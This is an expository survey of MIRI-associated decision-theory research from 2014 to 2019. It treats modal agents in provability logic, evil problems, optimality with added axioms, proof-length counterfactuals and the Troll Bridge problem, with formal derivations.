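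## Fair problems and what can be proved optimal, 2014 to 2015

Slepnev's lemmas guarantee a good choice only when PA can prove what each action yields. In 2014 Fallenstein, LaVictoire and others around MIRI asked whether there is a class of problems on which a proof-based agent does as well as any agent could. To answer this, they defined problems and agents exactly in the provability logic GL.

No computer can run a program with a halting oracle, so each new problem for such an agent needs its own argument about what the agent does. In GL, the agent and its problem become formulas, and a computer can work out which are true. Testing whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time on long formulas. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that this may not matter, because the formulas that describe these agents are mostly short. GL also guarantees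 that an agent behaves in exactly one way in each problem.

### Problems and theories as formulas

Fallenstein first sketched the definitions in the comments on the post where Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, restated his agent in provability logic. The actions are numbered from 1 to m, and the outcomes from 1 (best) to n (worst).

- A **modal agent** is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ without variables, where Aᵢ means "the agent takes action i". GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
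- A **modal decision problem** is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) with a gap a for an agent. Pⱼ(a) means "an agent that acts as a does gets outcome j".
- A **modal decision theory** is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u) with a gap u for the outcomes. Tᵢ(u) means "take action i", and u may occur only inside boxes.

GL must also prove that exactly one formula in each problem and in each theory is true, whatever fills the gap. The restriction on u exists because the universe can run the agent, but if the agent also ran the universe, neither would ever finish. The agent may therefore depend only on what is provable about the universe.

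To find out what theory T does in problem P, insert the problem into the theory, which gives T(P(a)). Every a is now inside a box, so the theorem of de Jongh and Sambin applies, in a version for several formulas at once. It provides an agent A for which GL proves

> Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)), for each action i.

Any other agent that satisfies these equivalences is provably equivalent to A. In GL, we can substitute provably equivalent formulas for each other anywhere, even inside boxes, so the outcome P(A) is also determined up to provable equivalence.

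Slepnev's smallest example has an agent that either acts or refrains, and it acts if and only if PA proves "if I act, the outcome is good". If A means that it acts and O that the outcome is good, then A ↔ □(A → O). The fixed points are as follows:

| The outcome is good | A is equivalent to | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| always | ⊤ (a fixed truth) | acts |
| never | □⊥ | refrains |
| if the agent acts | ⊤ | acts |
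| if the agent refrains | □⊥ | refrains |

In the last row, A ↔ □(A → ¬A) is equivalent to A ↔ □¬A, the self-refuting program from before. The agent acts only if PA is inconsistent, so in fact it does not act, and it gets the good outcome. The agent succeeds in every row where success is possible.

### Extensional problems

Some problems are plainly unfair to an agent, such as one that pays a million to everybody except followers of one particular theory. Fallenstein's definition of fairness excludes these. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves, for any agents a and b,

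> (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Here a ↔ b means that the two agents take the same action, and the whole formula means that if they do, they get the same outcome. An extensional problem therefore assigns one fixed outcome to each action, regardless of how the agent chose it.

A problem meets this condition if a appears only outside boxes. Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem is of this kind, because its predictor runs the agent. A problem in which a appears inside a box can fail the condition. Suppose a problem gives a reward if PA proves that the agent takes action 1. One agent always takes action 1. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise. Since PA is consistent, both take action 1, but PA proves this only for the first agent, so only that agent gets the reward.

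Slepnev's idea of fairness was narrower. It required that each action imply some outcome and that the agent be able to prove these implications. He remarked that his agent obviously gives the right answer in all such problems. Extensionality doesn't require the agent to prove anything, so a problem can be fair by that definition and still defeat a chosen theory.

### The evil problem

A LessWrong user called drnickbone described such a problem in words. A predictor offers the two boxes from Newcomb's problem. It has simulated an agent that follows timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, in this same problem, without examining the player. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. A player that follows this theory reasons that its choice must match the simulation's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A causal agent can work out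 this reasoning and conclude that the million is there, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes, because the simulation's result is the same whoever is playing.

Several readers objected that a simulation of "this same problem" might not be well defined, since the problem includes the simulation. Fallenstein's version, known as the evil problem, answers this with the fixed-point theorem. Choose any modal decision theory T with at least two actions, and proceed as follows:

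1. Let F(a, b) be the problem that gives agent a the best outcome if a and b act differently, and the second-best outcome if they act alike.
2. By the fixed-point theorem, there is an agent B with Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for each action i.
3. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B).

Since P(B) is F(B, B), line 2 means that B is what T does in P. An agent that follows T therefore acts like B and gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that always takes some other action gets the best one. The gap a occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. So no modal decision theory is optimal on every extensional problem.

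Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a version for philosophers that needs no provability logic. A player may take a transparent box with $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it, and holds $2,000 otherwise. If X permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while a player who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X permits the opaque box, that box is empty, so a player who takes the transparent box does at least as well as any follower of X and may do better.

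In Newcomb's problem, causal theorists explain the difference in winnings by the money each player had in front of them. Skalse points out that they can't do that here, since every player faces the same boxes with the same contents. The problem also doesn't require anyone to predict the player, only to compute what X recommends, which must be possible if people are to follow X at all.

One could answer that the players don't face the same problem, because a player who knows that she follows X has different beliefs about how her action relates to the contents of the box. Skalse thinks this may work, but evidential and causal agents who know their own theories also have different beliefs in Newcomb's problem, so the same standard would forbid comparing them there. Another answer is that X is right to recommend the $1,000, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box.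 Fallenstein said something similar about evil problems. *This* agent would still have got the second-best outcome if it had returned another action, and it looks bad only beside a different agent. Skalse objects that, on this answer, someone who follows another theory and takes the $2,000 isn't making a mistake either, so what is rational would depend on which theory a person already holds.

### Does the winner only compute more?

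Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion of Fallenstein's result, first suggested that an agent might escape by choosing at random in a way that the universe can't observe. But drnickbone had already posed a problem for such agents. A predictor puts a million in whichever of ten boxes a simulated follower of the theory is least likely to choose, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. The follower does best by choosing each box with equal probability, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the million. Any other agent can work out that the million is in box 1 and take it.

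Christiano's better-known reply is that these problems use a computational trick. To beat theory T, the winner has to work out what T does and then act, so it must think for longer than an agent that follows T. An agent with eleven years to think can be expected to beat one with ten. If someone told the follower of T what the winner does, it could do the same and earn as much. On this view the winner does better because it has information the loser lacks, not because it is wiser.

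This explains the case where the problem is only a hard computation. It is less convincing for the version with Newcomb's boxes, as emerged in the same discussion. Suppose the opaque box contains the million if a simulated follower of T takes one box *after being told* that a causal agent takes both. The real follower is told the same thing, still reasons that its choice matches the simulation's, and takes one box. The causal agent takes both and earns $1,000 more.

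### Optimality with an added axiom

The first kind of loss occurs when the agent can't work out the problem's payoffs. Fallenstein proved that the agent that searches from the best outcome down can avoid this loss if it searches for proofs in a theory stronger than PA.

> **Theorem.** For every provably extensional problem P there is a true sentence φ such that this agent, when it searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get in P.

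Provability logic can still express this as long as φ is a formula of GL without variables. PA plus φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so "PA plus φ proves ψ" is written □(φ → ψ).

Since P is extensional, each action i leads to a fixed outcome f(i). The proof takes φ to be the sentence saying that an agent that always takes action 1 gets f(1), an agent that always takes action 2 gets f(2), and so on for every action. This sentence is true, though PA alone may not prove it. Let i be an action with the best outcome.

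1. If the agent takes action i, it acts like the agent that always takes action i, so by extensionality the two get the same outcome. By φ, this outcome is f(i).
2. The stronger theory therefore proves "if the agent takes action i, it gets outcome f(i)".
3. The search reaches this proof unless it stops earlier. It stops earlier only with a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good.
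4. The agent takes the action it has stopped at. The stronger theory is sound, because φ is true, so the agent really gets the outcome in the proof.

No agent can do better than f(i), so the result is optimal.

A small example, worked out from the definitions, illustrates the theorem on an evil problem. Let T be the same best-first agent with plain PA and two actions, testing action 1 before action 2. In its own evil problem, T always gets the second-best outcome, and PA proves this. PA can therefore prove that an action leads to the best outcome only by proving that T does not take that action. PA proves this of neither action, because T would then take an action that PA had proved it does not take. T's first successful test is therefore "action 1 leads to the second-best outcome", and it takes action 1. Any other agent that takes action 2 gets the best outcome.

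PA can't prove that T takes action 1, because that would refute action 2. But it can prove that T takes action 2 only if □□⊥ holds, that is, only if PA proves its own inconsistency. The following are theorems of PA:

1. □¬A₁ → A₁, because T's first test then succeeds.
2. □¬A₁ → □⊥. If PA refutes action 1, it also proves □¬A₁ by P3, so by line 1 it proves A₁ as well.
3. A₂ → □¬A₂, because T takes action 2 only if its second test succeeds.
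4. □¬A₂ → (A₂ or □¬A₁), because the second test then succeeds unless the first already has.
5. □¬A₂ → □□¬A₁. If PA refutes action 2, it proves □¬A₂ by P3, and then line 4 leaves only □¬A₁.
6. A₂ → □□⊥, from lines 2, 3 and 5.

So a theory with the true axiom ¬□□⊥ can prove that T takes action 1 and that action 2 leads to the best outcome in this problem. A best-first agent that uses this stronger theory takes action 2.

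In this example φ did not have to list the payoffs, and Fallenstein and the programmer Marcello Herreshoff noticed that it never has to. A theorem in George Boolos's textbook on provability logic reduces every formula of GL without variables to a combination of □⊥, □²⊥, □³⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not", where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front of it. Only finitely many of these occur in a given formula, and all of them are false because PA is sound. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ refutes all of them up to n, so for a large enough n it decides the formula. So for any extensional problem, PA plus a strong enough axiom of this form can prove the list of payoffs. According to a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein also checked that the optimality theorem should hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule.

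That post proves a stronger theorem, which Christiano had suggested. For any modal theory T and any provably extensional problem, if the best-first agent's axioms are true and prove which action T takes and what T gets for it, the agent does at least as well as T. The proof is the one above, with T's action in place of action i. The theorem formalizes Christiano's reply about extra thinking.

For every extensional problem there is an n that is large enough, but no single n is large enough for every problem. The agent that uses PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥ is itself a modal decision theory, so it has an evil problem of its own, which an agent with a larger n can solve. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to know in advance how strong a theory its problems will require. The length limit in Slepnev's first agent similarly had to be large enough for the problem. Once the axioms are strong enough to prove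 the payoffs of an extensional problem, adding more true axioms does no harm. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran also proved a version of the theorem for agents with bounded proof length.

### Two problems that no modal theory can both solve

The theorem requires that the problem mention the agent's action only in ways that don't affect extensionality. LaVictoire showed, in an example worked out with Herreshoff, how easily the guarantee fails without this condition. In the example, an agent can take action a or refuse it, and there is one good outcome and one bad outcome.

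- **Universe 1:** the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent takes a.
- **Universe 2:** the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does not take a.

An agent that always takes action a succeeds in universe 1, and an agent that never takes it succeeds in universe 2, but no modal decision theory succeeds in both.

For a given theory T, write X for "T takes a in universe 1" and Y for "T takes a in universe 2".

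1. PA proves □⊥ → (X ↔ Y). If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so every formula that begins with a box is true. T's formulas refer to the outcome only inside boxes, so they have the same truth values in both universes.
2. Suppose that T succeeds in both universes. Then PA proves X, and PA proves ¬Y.
3. From these and line 1, PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts its soundness.

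The argument depends on what T would do if PA were inconsistent, a case that never arises. T could not then tell the two universes apart and would have to act the same way in both. PA can't rule this case out, so it can't prove that T acts differently in the two universes. Because these universes reward T only for what PA can prove about its actions, T may in fact take a in universe 1 and refuse it in universe 2, and still get no reward in at least one of them.

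Stronger axioms for the agent don't help, because the argument covers every modal theory, including those that search for proofs in PA plus ¬□ⁿ⊥. With the definitions used here, the argument also carries over if the predictor is strengthened so that the universes use PA+100, which is PA with the axiom ¬□¹⁰⁰⊥. In *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt*, a contributor raised this case and thought that a single agent could then win in both universes, by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. But if □¹⁰¹⊥ holds, PA refutes the extra axiom, so PA+100 proves everything and both universes pay. T again can't distinguish them, and line 1 holds with □¹⁰¹⊥ in place of □⊥. If T succeeded in both universes, PA+100 would prove ¬□¹⁰¹⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+100, so Gödel's theorem applies as before.

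The result is limited to modal theories, whose choices depend on a universe only through what is provable about its outcomes. An ordinary program could compare the text of the universe's code with two stored texts and return "take a" for one and "refuse" for the other. PA can prove what the program returns by following the comparison step by step, so the program succeeds in both universes. This program is a lookup table for two problems, not a theory of choice, but it shows that the impossibility depends on how modal agents reason, not on the universes alone.

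### A predictor that reasons by proof

A small change to Newcomb's problem has the same effect as LaVictoire's universes. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. An agent that always takes one box gets the million, because PA proves what it does. The best-first agent with plain PA never gets it. If PA proved that this agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take both, and therefore, vacuously, that taking both leads to $1,001,000, the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take both boxes, so PA would have proved something false.

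PA is sound, so there is no proof that the agent takes one box, and the opaque box is empty whatever the agent does. Fallenstein and Soares first reached a different conclusion about this agent on a whiteboard. They found the error in their proof after the result of a program they had written to evaluate such agents in GL contradicted their conclusion.

An evidential agent takes one box here and a causal agent takes both, as usual, if they believe that the predictor is reliable and don't already know what they will do. The proof-based agent has difficulty because its search for the best outcome acts as a chicken rule, which makes its action unprovable, and this predictor pays only for a provable action. Prediction alone does not cause the difficulty, since the agent took one box when the predictor ran its code.

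### Losing to a worse predictor

In 2011, Slepnev described a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither receives anything. Soares and Fallenstein consider a human who plays against a proof-based agent that can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know in detail how the agent works but has heard that it is an excellent predictor. The human needs no formal proof to conclude that the agent will foresee a 9 and respond with a 1, and therefore writes 9.

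The agent simulates the human and learns that the human writes 9. It proves that writing 1 yields $1 and that every other number yields nothing, so it writes 1. The human receives $9 because the agent can predict the human's choice. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's advantage to that of moving first.

One response is that the agent's result needs no explanation, because 1 is the best answer to 9, and a rock with "9" painted on it would also receive $9 from this agent. But the rock would show 9 to any opponent, whereas the human chose 9 because of what could be inferred about this one. Against a program known to always write 5, the same human would write 5, and both would receive $5. The game is extensional if the human's number is fixed, and the agent then plays it perfectly. But if the number depends on how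 the agent reasons, the game isn't extensional and the agent is doing badly in it.

Policy selection doesn't solve this. It keeps the agent's observations out of its proofs, which was enough to solve the hitchhiker problem. But the agent derives the human's 9 from a description of the human rather than observing it. It would derive any other consequence of the universe's code the same way, and it has no rule for ignoring what it has derived.

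The theorem therefore covers fewer problems than the word "fair" suggests. It excludes problems that punish an agent for the name of its theory, and few people would object to that. It also excludes any problem whose outcome depends on what someone can prove about the agent's action, even if the prover is harmless, such as a Newcomb predictor who uses proofs. Parfit's hitchhiker can be excluded too, if the driver predicts whether the traveller will pay by reasoning about the traveller's code instead of running it. So whether these two problems are fair depends on how the prediction is made, which philosophers had usually left open.

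## Problems with a provable punishment, 2015 to 2019

In LaVictoire's two universes, an agent's reward depends on what PA can prove about its action. In 2015 Fallenstein described a problem in which provability affects only whether an agent is punished, and no agent is ever punished if PA is sound. The agent that searches from the best outcome down still gives up the best outcome, because PA proves that the action leading to it would be punished.

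The problem has two actions and three outcomes. Action 2 always leads to the middle outcome. Action 1 leads to the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it leads to the worst. With outcome 1 as the best and outcome 3 as the worst, the formulas are:

> P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁
>
> P₂ = a₂
>
> P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁

An agent gets the worst outcome only if it takes action 1 after PA has proved that it doesn't. Because PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that takes action 1, so every such agent gets the best outcome. For a program that returns 1 without any reasoning, P₁ reduces to ¬□⊥, the true statement that PA is consistent.

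### Why the agent avoids the better action

Suppose that the agent tests action 1 before action 2 for each outcome. As before, Aᵢ means that it takes action i, and Uⱼ means that it gets outcome j. The following are theorems of PA:

1. □(A₂ → U₂), because A₂ → U₂ follows from the definition of the problem.
2. A₁ → (□(A₁ → U₁) or □(A₁ → U₂)). By line 1, the search ends at the latest when it tests action 2 for the middle outcome. It can therefore return 1 only if one of these two earlier tests succeeds.
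3. □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → □(A₁ → U₃), because U₃ is A₁ ∧ □¬A₁.
4. (□(A₁ → □¬A₁) and A₁) → □¬A₁. By lines 2 and 3, PA then proves two different outcomes for action 1, and no agent gets two outcomes.
5. □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → (A₁ → □¬A₁), which is line 4 rearranged.
6. A₁ → □¬A₁, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.
7. A₁ → U₃, from line 6.

So PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome. The agent takes action 2, since by line 6 it could take action 1 only if PA had proved that the agent doesn't take action 1.

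The converse of line 6 is also a theorem. If PA refutes action 1, it proves A₁ → U₁ vacuously, and the agent's first test succeeds. A₁ is therefore equivalent to □¬A₁. Like the earlier self-refuting program, the agent takes action 1 only in the models of PA where □⊥ holds. So it has alternative worlds in which it takes action 1, but in all of them it acts on a supposed proof that it won't, which is what the problem punishes.

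The optimality theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only provably extensional problems. Fallenstein suspected that this problem isn't provably extensional, which can be confirmed by comparing an agent that always takes action 1 with one that takes it only if PA is consistent. PA can't rule out that it is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. In that case both agents take action 1, but PA disproves this only for the second, so the first gets the best outcome and the second gets the worst.

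Fallenstein's proof doesn't carry over to agents that use a theory stronger than PA. An agent that searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥ gets the best outcome. Suppose its first test succeeds, so it takes action 1. PA can verify this, so PA proves A₁. If PA also proved ¬A₁, it would be inconsistent, contrary to the axiom. The stronger theory therefore proves that if the first test succeeds, A₁ → U₁ holds. The first test is a search for a proof of A₁ → U₁ in this same theory, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and the agent takes action 1. To defeat this agent in the same way, the problem has to punish it for what the stronger theory proves.

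### Third-person counterfactuals

Every agent already loses in its own evil problem, so Fallenstein was less concerned about the lost outcome than about how hard the mistake is to detect. The optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents, but someone who wants to know whether an agent chose well would rather ask what the same agent would have got from another action. In *Third-person counterfactuals* (2015), Fallenstein uses the title term for counterfactuals used to judge another agent's decision, as opposed to first-person counterfactuals, which an agent considers while making its own.

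Fallenstein's definition reuses the agent's own method, with an added check for spurious proofs. Action i leads to outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. There are three possible cases:

| What PA proves about action i | Answer |
|---|---|
| exactly one outcome | action i leads to that outcome |
| that the agent doesn't take it, and hence every outcome | none: "not enough counterfactuals" |
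| no outcome | none: "ambiguous counterfactuals" |

In the second case, the agent does not take the action in any model of PA. In the third, it takes the action in several models, and the outcome differs among them. In both cases the definition gives no answer, which is better than a wrong one. For the program that always returns Low, Soares and Fallenstein's procedure picked Medium as the best action, whereas this definition gives no answer about Medium or High.

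Fallenstein calls a problem fully informative for an agent if every action leads to some outcome in this sense. In such a problem, the agent that searches from the best outcome down always makes the best choice by this standard. It can't stop early at an outcome that no action leads to, because a proof of that outcome for some action would refute the action, and PA refutes none of the actions. Fallenstein considered this result rather trivial but found the definition useful as a conceptual tool. He introduced it partly to show that an agent can choose badly even in a fully informative problem.

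In other problems, the lack of an answer is a sign that the agent may do badly. Suppose action 1 earns a reward if PA is consistent and action 2 earns it otherwise. PA can't prove an outcome for either action, so the agent takes a default action, which may be wrong. The definition classes both actions as ambiguous, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to do well.

The punishment problem, by contrast, is fully informative:

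- PA proves A₂ → U₂, and it doesn't refute action 2, because the agent really takes it.
- PA proves A₁ → U₃, and it doesn't refute action 1, because the agent would then take action 1 and PA would be unsound.

So each action leads to exactly one outcome, and the agent's choice of action 2 satisfies the definition. The check for spurious proofs passes because "action 1 leads to the worst outcome" isn't vacuously true. There are models where the agent takes action 1, and the statement holds in all of them.

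In the discussion of the definition, Fallenstein considered an agent that starts with PA and moves to a stronger theory whenever it finds the counterfactuals ambiguous. This could help with the problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent. In the punishment problem, though, PA alone gives an unambiguous answer, so the agent would never reach the stronger theory that could correct it.

Although provable implication gives the wrong answer about action 1, it also passes some more general tests. In May 2015, a participant in MIRI's decision theory workshop suggested checking logical counterfactuals against three axioms that Galles and Pearl had published in 1998 for causal counterfactuals. If we read □(x → y) as "if x were true, y would be true", two of the axioms are theorems of GL. One says that if x were true, x would be true. The other says that if w would be true given x, then supposing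 w as well as x changes nothing. The third axiom, which is about causal loops, can fail, but it is less clear that a logical counterfactual should satisfy it.

### Proof length as a mark of the real counterfactual

At the same workshop, Garrabrant proposed comparing the lengths of proofs instead of checking only whether a proof exists. He conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ. This seems to work in the 5-and-10 problem, where the natural proofs are short and a proof that taking the five yields something else has to go through the agent's code.

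Garrabrant deliberately left the conjecture informal. He had no definition of a legitimate counterfactual consequence, and thought a definition would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he gave examples. 3SAT is a standard hard problem in computer science, and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class NP, which would make P equal to NP. "P equals NP" is therefore a legitimate consequence of "there is a fast algorithm for 3SAT", whether or not such an algorithm exists, while "P does not equal NP" is not, even though the material conditional "if there is a fast algorithm for 3SAT, then P does not equal NP" is true if P and NP differ. Likewise, "the box is empty" is a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes" in Newcomb's problem, even for someone who takes only one.

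Garrabrant took "much shorter" to mean half as long until someone found a counterexample. He didn't fix a formal system, because he wanted to exclude counterexamples in which PA can't prove the correct conditional but a stronger theory proves it quickly, and that quick proof is why we believe it. The conjecture gave only a sufficient condition, so a consequence could be legitimate without a short proof. Most people at the workshop at first thought the conjecture had to be false, but they failed to find a counterexample and began to call it the Trolljecture.

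Two counterexamples to the conjecture appeared within weeks. Fallenstein pointed out that the punishment problem is one, since PA proves that action 1 leads to the worst outcome and doesn't prove that it leads to any other. Sam Eisenstat, who had been looking for a counterexample independently, gave a simpler one in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

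### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat's universe pays 10 for action 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 pays 5:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 → U()=10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

The agent is a shortened version of the one that searches from the best outcome down. Action 2 obviously yields 5, so if the agent can't prove that action 1 yields 10, it doesn't need to search further.

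PA proves that action 1 pays 0. To show this, let X be the sentence "A()=1 and U() is not 0", and suppose within PA that X is true. Then:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise U() would return 0.
2. The agent returned 1, so its search succeeded, and □(A()=1 → U()=10).
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so □(A()=1).
4. □(U()=10), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA doesn't refute X. Refuting X means proving A()=1 → U()=0. With line 3, this would give a proof of U()=0, and with line 4 a contradiction, contrary to line 1.

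Line 5 is the statement that PA plus the axiom X is consistent. Its derivation used no assumption besides X, so PA plus X proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA thus refutes X, which means that PA proves A()=1 → U()=0.

PA doesn't prove the opposite conditional, that the agent gets something other than 0 if it takes action 1. In the models where □⊥ holds, PA appears to prove everything, so the agent's search succeeds, and it takes action 1 and gets 0. Since the conditional with payoff 0 has a short proof and its opposite has none, Garrabrant's conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. PA also proves A()=1 → □⊥, so by the same reasoning arithmetic would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

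The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Most people would say it would have got 10 by taking action 1, since PA is consistent and the agent's choice doesn't affect that. Eisenstat allows that someone unsure about such a strange supposition might give some probability to both 10 and 0, but he finds it surprising that an account of counterfactuals should be certain of 0, the less intuitive answer.

Comparing a proof's length with that of a proof that doesn't exist may seem unfair, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. The proof that action 1 gives utility 0 still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n, because it refers to the limit without running through the search. PA now also proves that action 1 gives utility 10, because working through the agent's whole search shows that the agent takes action 2, which makes the conditional vacuously true.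 This second proof must be longer than n. If there were one within the limit, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA would then prove that U() is both 10 and 0. By choosing a large n, we can therefore make the misleading proof shorter than the other by any factor we like.

### Reasoning from an act to its cause

Eisenstat traced the error to the inference in line 2 of the proof, from the agent's action to the success of its search. He called this causally backwards, because the search causes the action. The inference is logically valid, since if the agent took action 1, its search did succeed. But when we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we don't usually revise our view of what led up to the action.

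Pearl's interventions prevent this, because they let a supposed action change only what comes after it. Eisenstat concluded that logic didn't yet have a good analogue of this operation. A proof in PA can use any fact about the agent's code, and nothing in PA distinguishes the facts that explain an action from those that follow from it. A proof that reasons from a program's output to the consistency of arithmetic makes the same kind of inference as the onlooker who said that Fred would have jumped from the roof only if there had been a net.

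Another response is that counterfactuals depend on what one knows. People at the workshop had discussed this idea, and Eisenstat considered it when he first posted a counterexample. We know that PA is consistent, so for us action 1 would yield 10. PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so an agent that reasons in PA may reach another answer. Eisenstat found this unconvincing because missing information would explain only why PA couldn't prove what action 1 yields, but PA does prove that it yields 0, as though the agent's choice determined whether arithmetic is consistent.

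### A second attempt with proof lengths

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a different starting point, which came out of conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop. The person evaluating the counterfactual first adds everything they want to keep true as axioms, even if these axioms contradict the supposed action. They then compare the lengths of the shortest proofs of a sentence and its negation from these axioms. This gives a value between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the sentence has a much shorter proof than its negation.

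In Eisenstat's problem, the axioms are those of PA together with "PA is consistent" and "A()=1". They are inconsistent, since PA proves A()=1 → □⊥, so every sentence can eventually be proved from them. But U()=10 follows almost immediately, because action 1 gives utility 10 if PA is consistent, and the axioms state both that the agent takes action 1 and that PA is consistent. The shortest known proof of U()=0, by contrast, relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The value for U()=10 is therefore close to 1, as intuition requires.

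This method works well for suppositions that take a long time to refute. A mathematician can reason with some confidence about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because deriving a contradiction from that supposition takes a very long proof. If a contradiction has a short proof, every sentence and its negation do too, and all the values stay away from 0 and 1. So the method can't explain how mathematicians reasoned sensibly with naive set theory before Bertrand Russell found a paradox that follows from its axioms in only a few lines.

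The revised conjecture applied only to agents and universes definable in provability logic, and only to third-person counterfactuals. It did not cover agents that used these values to choose their own actions. Eisenstat found another counterexample, so this conjecture failed too. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length. It adapts a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences so that the method also gives definite answers about impossible worlds. This requires replacing ordinary probability distributions with a more general kind of valuation.

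### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge* (Demski, 2019) gave Eisenstat's example a name and a story, which made it easier to look up and follow. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and, less certainly, the story to Benson-Tilsen. In the story, a traveller wants to cross a bridge, but a troll under it will blow it up if the traveller crosses for a dumb reason, such as relying on an inconsistent logic. The traveller can also wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

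```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent, return −10
    if A() = cross, return 10
    return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A()=cross → U()=10", return cross
    if PA proves "A()=stay → U()=10",  return stay
    if PA proves "A()=cross → U()=0",  return cross
    if PA proves "A()=stay → U()=0",   return stay
    otherwise return stay
```

"Stay" means staying off the bridge. As before, the agent searches from the best outcome down. It doesn't test for −10 because it can always prove that staying off yields 0.

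Write C for "A()=cross", and let B be the sentence C → U()=−10. The aim is to show that PA proves □B → B. Within PA, suppose that □B and C are both true. Then:

1. □(C → U()=10) or □(C → U()=0). The agent crosses only if its first or third test succeeds.
2. □¬C. By □B and line 1, PA proves two different utilities for crossing, and U() returns only one number.
3. □(C → U()=10), from line 2, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.
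4. □□(C → U()=10), from line 3 by P3.
5. □C, from line 4. PA proves that the first test succeeds, and the code says that the agent then crosses.
6. □⊥, from lines 2 and 5.
7. U()=−10, from C, line 6 and the code of U().

This shows that if □B holds, then C implies U()=−10, which is B. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. In other words, PA proves that if the agent crosses, the troll blows up the bridge.

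The agent stays off the bridge and gets 0, because its first three tests fail and the fourth succeeds. If PA proved that crossing yields 10, or that it yields 0, then with B it could also prove that the agent doesn't cross. The first test would then succeed vacuously and the agent would cross, so PA would be unsound. Staying off yields 0, so PA could prove that it yields 10 only by proving that the agent doesn't stay off. The second test would then succeed and the agent would stay off, so PA would again be unsound.

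Demski's version of the proof infers the inconsistency of PA directly from two utilities for crossing. Several readers got stuck on this step, because two utilities for crossing imply only that the agent doesn't cross. One of them supplied the missing steps (lines 3 to 6 above). Another commenter filled the gap by assuming that PA is consistent and using the fact that a consistent PA can't refute an action of this agent, though proving that fact takes the same steps.

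Another reader objected that Demski applied Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. In general this isn't allowed, because a proof of "if P, then □Q → Q" doesn't give a proof of "if P, then Q". The objection doesn't affect the version here, since B contains the assumption as its antecedent, and □B → B is a theorem without any assumption.

### Staying off the bridge and being sure it would explode

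A program that always crosses gets 10, so the agent gives up 10 by staying off. Demski doesn't blame it for this, because whether crossing is safe depends on the consistency of PA, which the agent can't prove if PA is consistent. Staying off guarantees 0 and crossing has no guaranteed payoff, so an agent that acts only on proofs reasonably stays off.

Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing. If the agent can't tell whether PA is consistent, it should be unsure what would happen on the bridge. Instead, PA proves that the bridge would explode if it crossed. The agent reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, which goes beyond caution.

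The models of PA show where this certainty comes from. By B, the agent crosses only if □⊥ holds. Conversely, if □⊥ holds, the agent's first test succeeds and it crosses. There are thus two kinds of model:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent crosses | no model | −10 |
| Agent stays off | 0 | no model |

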